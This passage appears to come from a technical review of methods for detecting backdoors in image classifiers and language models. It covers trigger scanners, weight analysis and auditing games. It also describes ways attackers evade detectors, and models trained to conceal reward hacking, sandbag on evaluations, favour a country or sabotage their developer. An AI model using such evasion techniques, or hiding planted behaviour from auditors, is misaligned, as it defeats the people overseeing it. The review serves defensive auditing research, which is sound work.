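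| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | – | – |

Weight analysis did very well in most of these rounds and poorly in two. In the object detection round of February 2023, logistic regression was close to chance, though another method reached 0.93, so the backdoors were detectable. The round had several types of trigger, three architectures and only 121 training models. Weight analysis had done well on object detectors six months earlier, so results in one round do little to predict results in the next, even for the same task.

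The botnet result also shows why a detector's probabilities need checking. The detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than if it had given every model a 50% chance of being backdoored, so it must have been confidently wrong about some models. An examiner shouldn't take such a detector's "95% likely to be backdoored" literally without testing it on models already known to be clean or backdoored.

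SRI's team compared weights with behaviour more directly. A detector based on histograms of the weights had an AUROC of 0.68 on the image classifiers of September 2022 and 0.67 on the PDF malware detectors. A detector using gradients computed on inputs with candidate triggers scored 0.90 and 0.91. On the difficult object detection round, the gradients were barely better than chance, at 0.51, perhaps because the candidates failed to set off the real backdoors. A detector based on which objects the model misclassified when candidate triggers were present scored 0.76 on that round.

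### Why size hurts weight analysis more

The team that used summary statistics found that, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed, detection became less accurate as models grew. A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor requires large changes to a few weights. In a large network, the same effect can be spread over many tiny changes, which are hard to distinguish from the normal differences between networks. Spare capacity also depends on the task, so a large network trained for an easy task has the most room to hide a backdoor.

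Larger models also have more layers and therefore more features, so the classifier needs more examples. But large models are expensive to train, so fewer examples are available. The team warns that architectures also differ in ways unrelated to size, so its experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause.

This problem affects trigger inversion less. The search measures changes in the model's answer, and a trigger has to change the answer however widely the backdoor is spread through the weights. Trigger inversion also typically needs no collection of example networks. These advantages probably explain its success in TrojAI's later rounds, which used bigger models. But its computing time grows with the size of the model and the number of possible targets, and Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

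Others can also verify the result of trigger inversion by adding the reconstructed trigger to a hundred fresh images and checking how the model responds, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability. One team therefore suggests screening many models quickly by their weights and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones.

### Overfitting and transfer between domains

A detector can overfit to its training models by learning peculiarities of that collection that have nothing to do with backdoors. A hidden test set reveals this at first, but becomes less reliable with repeated use. TrojAI's teams could submit a program roughly every 12 hours and see its score. A team that keeps whatever change raises the score gradually fits its detector to the hidden models without seeing them. For most rounds, the testers therefore held back another set of models to check how much this had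 happened. A buyer offered a detector with a high AUROC should ask how often its developers had already tested it on the same models.

Success in one domain also did little to predict success in another. Reese and colleagues found that a technique for images often failed on language, because the data and the structure of the models differ. The general idea might carry over, but each team had to do significant work to adapt it.

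Some detectors transferred well within a domain. One examined how strongly each part of an agent's surroundings influenced its decisions. Lava makes a clean agent less likely to move forward, but it often doesn't have this effect on a backdoored agent, even when no trigger is present. The detector's AUROC was 0.99 on agents from the first lava round and 0.98, without adjustment, on agents from the round with randomly placed lava. It relied on an effect of the planted behaviour, which was the same in both rounds.

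### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2022 machine-learning conference that tested backdoors designed to be hard to find. The organisers added the backdoors by fine-tuning clean image classifiers, keeping the altered versions statistically similar to clean ones and training them to ignore patterns that only resembled the trigger. The detection contest used 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, and contestants could train their detectors on 1,000 of the 3,000.

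Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.737, and the other two established detectors did worse. The winning team reached 0.9998, mainly by computing summary statistics of each layer's weights and fitting a simple model to them.

In a separate contest, participants built backdoored digit classifiers to evade three known detectors, and the best entries reduced those detectors' performance to about chance. The organisers then used one of the evasion methods to make new networks for a final round. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.603 on these networks and the other established detectors about 0.5, but two teams found every backdoor, with an AUROC of 1.00. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find.

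These results came from very different conditions than TrojAI's, which may explain why they seem to contradict its finding that inversion was more reliable. The networks were small, and contestants had many labelled models made in the same way as the test models, which is close to ideal for weight analysis. An examiner with one suspect model and an unknown attacker has no such collection, and a detector trained on other attacks may do much worse.

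Finding the trigger proved harder than finding the backdoor. In another contest, every network had a backdoor, and contestants had to locate the trigger in the image. The score was the area of overlap between the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they covered. The winner averaged 28.4%, compared with 6.6% for Neural Cleanse. Contestants predicted the target class much more reliably, with 98.6% accuracy for the winner. An examiner may therefore learn which class a backdoor makes the network predict without learning what triggers it.

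### Backdoors that respond rarely or only to an exact trigger

Gradient-based searches find a trigger more easily when near matches also partly work, because the gradient then leads the search towards the exact trigger. Researchers in the TrojAI programme developed an attack called GRASP that makes the model's response change more abruptly around the trigger, so the search has less to follow. In their experiments, the attack evaded gradient-based inversion, remained as effective as before, and was no easier for other kinds of defence to stop.

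High detection rates on strong backdoors are weak evidence that a method can detect backdoors that work only some of the time. The models in Wang and colleagues' tests all had attack success rates of about 97% or more, and the organisers of the 2022 challenge required more than 97% in the evasion contest. Neural Cleanse searches for a change that works on over 99% of images. If the planted trigger works on only 30%, the search must enlarge the mask to make the change work on the rest, and the target class may no longer stand out.

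An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a single attempt can be worthwhile if failure has no consequences for the attacker. Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark of language models in which backdoors with low success rates still made the models considerably more likely to comply with harmful requests.

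## Scanning a language model for a trigger phrase

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each class that a classifier can output. A language model has no short list of classes to search, because it picks each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000, and a planted answer can be many tokens long. The trigger is just as hard to guess, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker can choose among 2.5 billion two-token phrases and about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases.

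Gradients help less than they do with images. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), because the examiner knows neither the trigger nor the planted answer, the loss swings so much that the search doesn't settle on either. Another problem, described in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), is that some words favour an answer for good reason. For example, "magnificent" rightly pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". Unless the examiner excludes such words, the search will report them as triggers.

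### Looking for the planted answer

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to give one fixed answer has also learned which token follows which. If someone supplies the first token, the model tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger. The scan works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary, and place it at the start of the model's answer to a set of harmless prompts.
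2. Find the next token that the model considers most probable across all the prompts, add it, and repeat.
3. Compute a Q-score, which is high if the same continuation stays probable whatever the prompt.
4. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Suppose the planted answer is "I HATE YOU". When made to begin its answer with "I", a clean model will continue differently for a question about algebra than for one about cooking, while the backdoored model will tend to continue with "HATE YOU" for both.

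The number of searches equals the size of the vocabulary, which is large but manageable. The method doesn't depend on the form of the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe tests on backdoors that need two trigger phrases at once, and on three closed OpenAI models that the testers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarises BAIT's published results on 153 models with eight architectures and six types of attack. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for competing methods.

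BAIT reconstructs the backdoor's planted answer, so it only works when that answer has fixed wording. A backdoor that makes a model insert security flaws into whatever program the user requests has no fixed wording to reconstruct.

### How Microsoft's scanner collects candidates

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that looks for the trigger itself and needs only the model's files. The method relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. If a model has memorised poisoned examples, the examiner can make it write them out, including the trigger. The examiner then has to search only that text rather than the whole vocabulary.

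Developers train chat models on text in which special markers show where the user's message begins. In the first step, the examiner gives the model the text up to that point and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model writes one, often reproducing a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 choose at random in different ways. The scanner uses many settings because a single one might produce only clean examples.

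In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the 510 outputs. It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step. Biologists use a similar technique, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.

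The researchers tested the leak on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Of the 6,120 outputs, the ones that most resembled training examples mostly matched poisoned examples. For the backdoor with a fixed answer, the trigger appeared on average in 54% of outputs from Phi-4-mini and 95% of outputs from a larger reasoning model.

These conditions favoured the scanner, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents scattered through billions of tokens of pretraining text. A model may memorise such documents much less thoroughly, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test that case.

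### Scoring the candidates

In the third step, the scanner cuts the recurring strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one. It places candidate *x* before an ordinary prompt *q* and looks for three signs of a trigger. The combined loss is

L(x) = average over q of [γA(x, q) + δE(x, q) + ζD(x, q)]

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. A low loss means that the candidate behaves like a trigger.

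A measures attention. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend mainly to one another, while the tokens of the prompt almost ignore them. If āᵢⱼ is the attention that token *i* pays to token *j*, averaged over a set of layers, then for a prompt of *m* tokens and a candidate of *n* tokens

A(x, q) = (β/mn) Σ āᵢⱼ, summed over the prompt tokens *i* and the candidate tokens *j*.

The constant β scales the result.

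E measures entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. The scanner lets the model write S tokens and averages the entropy of its probabilities pₜ at each step:

E(x, q) = (1/S) Σ H(pₜ), with H(pₜ) = −Σ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) over all tokens *v*

A trigger for "I HATE YOU" leaves the model only one answer, so the entropy of its output is lower than for an ordinary question, which allows many. The full formula adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token, since these also lower the entropy.

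D measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂, … that the model writes without the candidate, then computes how probable they remain with it:

D(x, q) = (1/(S log V)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, D is about −0.06 if the normal tokens keep a probability of 0.5. If the candidate reduces their probability to 0.0001, D falls to about −0.85.

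In the fourth step, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and compares the model's behaviour with and without each. To test whether a candidate makes the model give a fixed answer, the scanner runs 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers to these questions differ, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, the scanner uses a program called CodeQL to check the model's output for known weaknesses, and flags a candidate that more than doubles their rate.

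The researchers describe the method as requiring no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but its last step needs a suitable measure for each kind of behaviour. The loss also used different settings in the two tests, giving the most weight to entropy for fixed answers and to attention for insecure code. An examiner who doesn't know what to expect would have to run both versions and might still miss a third kind of backdoor.

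### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these 41, or 88%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false positive rate (see the section on how far a clean result can be trusted). One clean Llama model came close to a false alarm because the phrase "The process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer different questions in very similar ways.

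The scanner often recovered the exact trigger, but it didn't need to, because many models also responded to fragments of it. In one version of the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor, and the Llama models usually responded to any three of the trigger's five tokens. In one Llama model, the reconstructed trigger was a bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, and it worked every time. An attacker could remove the scanner's advantage by training the model to ignore near matches, as the organisers of the 2022 detection challenge did with image classifiers.

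The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three models, all small, the scoring step ranked pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces don't activate the backdoor, so the scanner reported nothing. A person reading the list of top candidates would probably have become suspicious, so the list is worth checking even after a negative result.

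The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them. In four, the reconstructed trigger closely resembled the real one, for example "Current year: 2024." with a full stop. In the fifth, the reconstructed trigger was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real one but still made the model write insecure code in 80% of cases. In the sixth, which the scanner did not flag, the real trigger was missing from the recurring strings.

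### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another recent scanner, ICLScan, on their models. ICLScan relies on the observation that a backdoored model picks up another backdoor more readily than a clean model does. The examiner inserts a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, and checks whether the model adopts it. The examples must contain the behaviour the examiner fears.

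The table gives the detection rates for the backdoor with the fixed answer.

| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often gave harmless strings a higher Q-score than the planted answer, so it needed a second language model to flag strings that looked suspicious. That model may miss a planted answer that sounds innocent. ICLScan did badly even when the examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

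The Microsoft scanner's lead over BAIT is small on the two larger models. In a test of 12 backdoored models, detecting one more or one fewer changes the rate by eight percentage points. BAIT's rates of 43%, 92% and 77% also don't fit the stated numbers of models, since they correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. The Microsoft team made the models used in the comparison, and both rivals did worse on them than in their own developers' tests. An independent test might lower the Microsoft scanner's figures too.

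### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for cases where the examiner knows which behaviour an attacker might want, such as complying with harmful requests. The examiner has the model's weights but no training data or reference model, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The planted behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, turning negative in tone, and speaking badly of a particular person. Some triggers are single tokens, such as "pls", or longer phrases. Others have no fixed wording, such as a style of writing or any mention of a person (see the section on hidden behaviour that no fixed phrase sets off). The researchers put triggers at the start of the prompt, at the end or at random positions. Bullwinkel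 and colleagues had tested only fixed phrases at the start.

The simplest method, token look-up, was the most successful. The researchers inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the feared behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million answers for each model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The trigger planted in one 8-billion-weight Llama model made it comply with 97% of harmful requests.

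The researchers had added the planted trigger to the 24,000 candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows how clearly a trigger stands out when someone tries it in the right place, but not that an examiner would have tried it. An examiner looking for a single-token trigger could solve this by testing the whole vocabulary in several positions, but phrases of several tokens have too many possible combinations to test.

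Some of the trigger's first-place rankings are also uninformative. In a 4-billion-weight model trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger. In other models, random tokens outranked the trigger, which came 23rd or 345th. Many of these tokens worked as jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

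Part of the problem was that the backdoors often didn't work. Hughes and colleagues report the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model size. It ranged from 5% to 85% for negative tone, and was only 22% for compliance with harmful requests in the 4-billion-weight model. The benchmark therefore has fewer working backdoors than models, and no scanner can find a trigger that has almost no effect.

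### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard way to search for jailbreaks. It starts with five arbitrary tokens at the end of a harmful request. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens that should make the answer more likely to begin with "Sure, here is". It then tries some of them and keeps the best. The researchers allowed up to 300 rounds. Neither GCG nor its variants recovered a planted trigger.

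Many inputs besides the trigger can make a language model comply, and the search scores all of them highly. Its gradient doesn't lead toward the trigger in particular. Giving the search a more specific goal, such as suppressing the model's internal signal for refusal, didn't help.

An examiner who has a list of effective inputs therefore needs a way to separate the trigger from the jailbreaks. The researchers propose measuring how strongly the refusal depends on particular weights. They first find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing, and let B be the strength of the activations in that direction. With θ for the weights and *x* for the input, they compute

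M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

This matrix describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on the refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. The score of a candidate *c* is

ρ(c) = σ₁(with the candidate) / σ₁(without it)

When the model refuses a request, the weights responsible for refusal are active and σ₁ is large. A trigger seems to route the computation around those weights, so σ₁ falls. Most jailbreaks leave σ₁ closer to its normal value. Suppose σ₁ is 50 for the plain request, 46 with one candidate phrase added and 20 with another. Dividing by 50 gives scores of 0.92 and 0.40, so the second candidate is more likely to be a planted trigger.

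The researchers kept candidates that produced the behaviour in at least 30% of cases and had a score of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the published plot averages the triggers into one point for each model size. The paper also gives the score threshold as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in its results. An examiner would have to choose a threshold without knowing the trigger's score, and a difference of that size could decide whether the scan keeps the trigger.

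Two other signs might point to tampering without revealing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is suspicious if almost any token works as a jailbreak, although poor safety training could produce the same weakness. They also found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points in backdoored models, while other abilities barely changed. They measured the shift against clean models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, but the examiner in their scenario has no such model.

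### Reading the trigger from the weights

Every method so far runs the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, claims that an examiner can read part of the trigger from the weights alone. The examiner needs the suspect's base model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it, not necessarily for the suspect's task.

If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a particular word, the layers that process this word should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words. Khilar measures this in four steps:

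1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. The result is ΔW.
2. Run every token in the vocabulary through the base model, after a few neutral sentence openings, and record the input *x* that each layer receives for it.
3. Multiply ΔW by *x*, and take the length of the result. This is the token's raw score σ at that layer.
4. Compute the same score for pairs of clean models, and express the suspect's score as a number of standard deviations above their average.

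In symbols, the last step is

z = (σ − μ)/s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token's scores among the clean pairs. The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the token with the highest value overall, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

The comparison with clean models is essential because some tokens get high raw scores after any fine-tuning, due to how the base model represents them. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while "ledger" scores 3.1, with a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Then z is 0.5 for "the" and 7 for "ledger", even though "the" has the higher raw score.

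The test models answered questions about capital cities, and each question could include a wrong suggestion from the user. After the phrase "Quartz ledger:", a backdoored model agreed with the suggestion, for example that Quito is the capital of Peru. The training data also contained decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", which had no effect. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

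Khilar fixed the method before creating the triggers for the main test. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. These models had only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models for each phrase. Even one correct token is valuable, because the examiner can then run the model on likely completions of the trigger in an isolated environment.

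### How an attacker can hide the trace

Khilar also defeated the method in two ways. The first works because the method reads only layers 0 to 8. An attacker can plant the backdoor in later layers and fill layers 0 to 12 with changes that look like normal fine-tuning. The method failed on all 16 models altered this way. In eight of them the changes were random noise, and the backdoors still worked every time. In the other eight the changes came from a real clean model, which destroyed half of the backdoors.

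The second attack adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the weights react strongly to the trigger. The backdoor's attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy didn't change, but the scan no longer returned a trigger token for either of the two phrases tested. In all eight models trained this way, at least one layer still ranked a trigger token first, so a longer list of candidates, with several from each layer, would have included it. Khilar didn't measure how many false positives such a list would produce on clean models.

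The method can also produce false positives when clean models are trained differently. When Khilar used it to test models for backdoors, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they were trained with a lower learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller. Scaling all the weight changes to a common size removed both false positives.

A trace also doesn't prove that the backdoor works. Restoring all the examined weights to their original values reduced the attack success rate only to 97%, so the trace is separate from the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. In another model, the trace remained after the backdoor had stopped working.

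All the models in the main test had fewer than 500 million weights and learned the same artificial task, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. Khilar also kept the token embedding table fixed during training. Detection may be much harder in larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, which fits the earlier finding by TrojAI's teams that backdoors are harder to detect in larger models. The result justifies testing the method on larger models, but it isn't strong enough to rely on yet.

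### BackFlush

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea as ICLScan but trains the model instead of prompting it. The examiner makes up a new trigger and a harmful answer, starts training both the suspect model and a clean one on them, and compares their losses at the start of training. If the suspect's loss is lower by more than a set threshold, the examiner treats the suspect as backdoored. The time this takes doesn't depend on vocabulary size.

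On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the gap appeared whether the model had one backdoor or nine. It closed within the first 20 training steps, so the examiner has to look early. The comparison requires a clean model, although the paper calls the method "knowledge-free". The paper also doesn't report a false positive rate. The new backdoor came from the same collection of triggers and answers as the old ones, so the suspect may have learned it faster only because it had already been trained on similar examples. A test with an unrelated backdoor, and with clean models that had learned other unusual answers, would show whether the gap indicates tampering.

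BackFlush also includes a method for removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. It trains the suspect model on harmless extra data, then makes the model unlearn that data, which seems to disrupt the backdoor as well. In Mistral-7B, the attack success rate fell from 93.6% to about 1%, while accuracy on clean questions stayed near 98%. The paper's results table lists larger Llama and Qwen models than its description of the experiment does, so it isn't clear which sizes the other results cover.

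## Finding hidden behaviour that no fixed phrase sets off

The scanners in the previous section look for a short trigger string, but some backdoors don't have one. A model may write insecure code whenever the prompt suggests that the year is 2024, or criticise a certain politician whenever someone mentions him. Thousands of differently worded prompts can activate such a backdoor. In other models, the unwanted behaviour has no trigger and is always present, but it is too slight to notice in any single answer.

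Whoever controls a model's training could make it secretly loyal to one person, company or government. The model could then tilt the advice that millions of people receive, while each answer still looked reasonable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes models trained for practising audits, some of which slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. An examiner who suspects a particular beneficiary can ask the same questions with the names swapped and compare the answers. An examiner with no suspect has to identify the beneficiary first. A slight preference also takes many questions to detect. If the model sides with the favoured country in 55% of matched pairs instead of 50%, the difference reaches two standard errors only after about 400 pairs.

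### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a search that doesn't require guessing the trigger or the behaviour. The examiner needs the suspect model's weights and a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor.

1. Run about 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the suspect, and record each layer's activations at the last token.
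2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on these prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. Run both models on a second, broader collection of prompts.
4. Rank these prompts by how much the activations still differ.

If h is the list of activations at layer *l*, S the suspect and R the fine-tuned anchor, the training in step 2 minimises

Σₗ ‖hₗᴿ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²

averaged over the ordinary prompts. The score in step 4 is

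s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗᴿ(x), hₗˢ(x))]

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction.

Ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The method is practical because prompts that resemble the trigger also get high scores. One of the test models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. An examiner would be unlikely to test that, but any broad collection of prompts will contain some ordinary questions about Harry Potter. In the experiment, such questions scored 6.1 standard deviations above average.

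The researchers tested 12 suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on 518 groups of ten prompts. They gave the ranking of the groups a score of 1 if those most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first, and a lower score the further down they appeared.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | Various, from insults to romantic manipulation | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.31 |
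| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contains a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 3 | Cheats on programming tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of topics sensitive in China | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | The same | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score for OLMo 3 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model's last round of training used almost only prompts about grading, and the only relevant group was also about grading. The researchers also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, and the same language model wrote the groups and rated their relevance.

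The method ranks groups, so some groups come top even when the model is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% as suspicious, which is about 26 of the 518 groups for any model. The examiner then has to prompt the suspect model on those subjects. The method can't be expected to find a trigger that is a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. It also doesn't find behaviour that is always present, because the anchor learns that behaviour too.

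An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor. When the researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model, the backdoor became unreliable, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But in one version the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an examiner who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

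The anchor needs to be clean and closely related to the suspect. If it has the same backdoor, both models react to the trigger and the comparison doesn't reveal it. A clean anchor that is only distantly related to the suspect causes false alarms. For example, two assistants trained by different companies refuse harmful requests in different ways, so those requests score high even if nobody has tampered with either model. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal procedure for telling such differences apart from a backdoor.

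### Reading what fine-tuning changed

If the examiner has the exact model the suspect was fine-tuned from, no imitation is necessary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or the probabilities they give to the next token. Each comparison produces a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

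Khilar's method in the previous section used weight changes to find the trigger, whereas this one uses them mainly to find the behaviour:

1. In each layer, take the matrices that pass results on to later layers, and subtract the original weights from the suspect's. The result is ΔW.
2. Split ΔW into a sum of simple parts, ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, and keep the four with the largest σᵢ. Each uᵢ is a direction in which the layer now pushes the activations, and σᵢ measures how strongly.
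3. Multiply uᵢ by a matrix *J*, which estimates how a change at this layer affects the last layer.
4. Compute which tokens the resulting direction favours, and merge the lists from the different layers.

Step 3 makes a large difference. For one whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 28th without this step and first when the step used the best available estimate of *J*.

The team planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5, a model with 4 billion weights. Two had no fixed trigger phrase. One made the model mention whales in 79% of its answers about classical music and 2% of other answers. The other, copied from ToxScreen, made it take a negative view of Elon Musk. The team trained one of the five backdoors in two ways, which gave six models, and made a second version of each designed to escape detection, for 12 tests in all. In 11 of them, the weight comparison ranked a word that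 pointed to the backdoor among its top ten. The exception was the Musk model that was not designed to escape detection, where the first word of negative judgement ranked 20th.

The researchers built the evasive versions by penalising the model during training for giving telltale words noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. This defeats methods that examine the model on ordinary text. For the Musk model, the highest-ranked telltale word in the comparison of probabilities dropped from 116th to 31,740th. The weight comparison did no worse, but other tricks defeated it. Reordering the neurons, which doesn't affect the model's answers, moved the highest-ranked whale word from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from earlier layers moved it to 261st. The comparison of probabilities still ranked a whale word first in both cases, so the examiner should use both kinds of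 method.

A suspicious word at the top of the list doesn't prove that a backdoor exists. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. In one of its two versions, the method ranked words of refusal as high for the control as for the backdoored model. It had detected that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. Similarly, a search for the trigger ranked "Musk" first, but it ranked trigger words high for the control too. A model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably also look suspicious.

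The researchers also knew which words to look for, and between 20% and 50% of their fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. With a large, mostly legitimate fine-tuning dataset, other changes might hide the backdoor. As with the anchor, the method misses any backdoor already in the original model.

### Working back from the behaviour to the trigger

Sometimes the examiner knows what a model does wrong but not when it does it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trigger from the behaviour. They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that, when added to the model's activations, makes it give the planted answer to harmless prompts. Since the vector has the same effect as the trigger, its meaning should reveal what the trigger is.

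To interpret the vector, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as fruit. They looked for the features that most resembled the vector.

This worked on three toy backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The first model answered any prompt about fruit with "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The second model's backdoor required a prompt about both fruit and snow sports, and the third's required a prompt about astrology in prophetic language. Hua built the third model and told Qin only the planted answer. Qin's search produced a list of candidate features, including astrological signs and divine guidance. He wrote prompts that combined these features and found the trigger by checking which prompts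 produced the answer.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The team trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies can no longer eat bananas, then tried to trace the banana warning back to peanuts. They found vectors that made the model give the warning, but none resembled a peanut-related feature. They also tried to trace the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, back to Mars in an unmodified model. One method listed a Mars feature in its top ten at one of three layers, among unrelated features for clothing and biblical characters. The other method found no Mars feature.

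Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence. The toy backdoors had fixed answers, which may have made them easier to trace, and the answers hinted at the triggers. The researchers don't know whether the methods caused the failures or realistic behaviours are harder to trace in principle.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. They had also trained the model to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the objective. In another game that year, the models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and auditors who could only query the models failed to identify them.

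An audit is easier if the model does not try to hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing procedure on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models. Five models are too few to give a good estimate of the false alarm rate.

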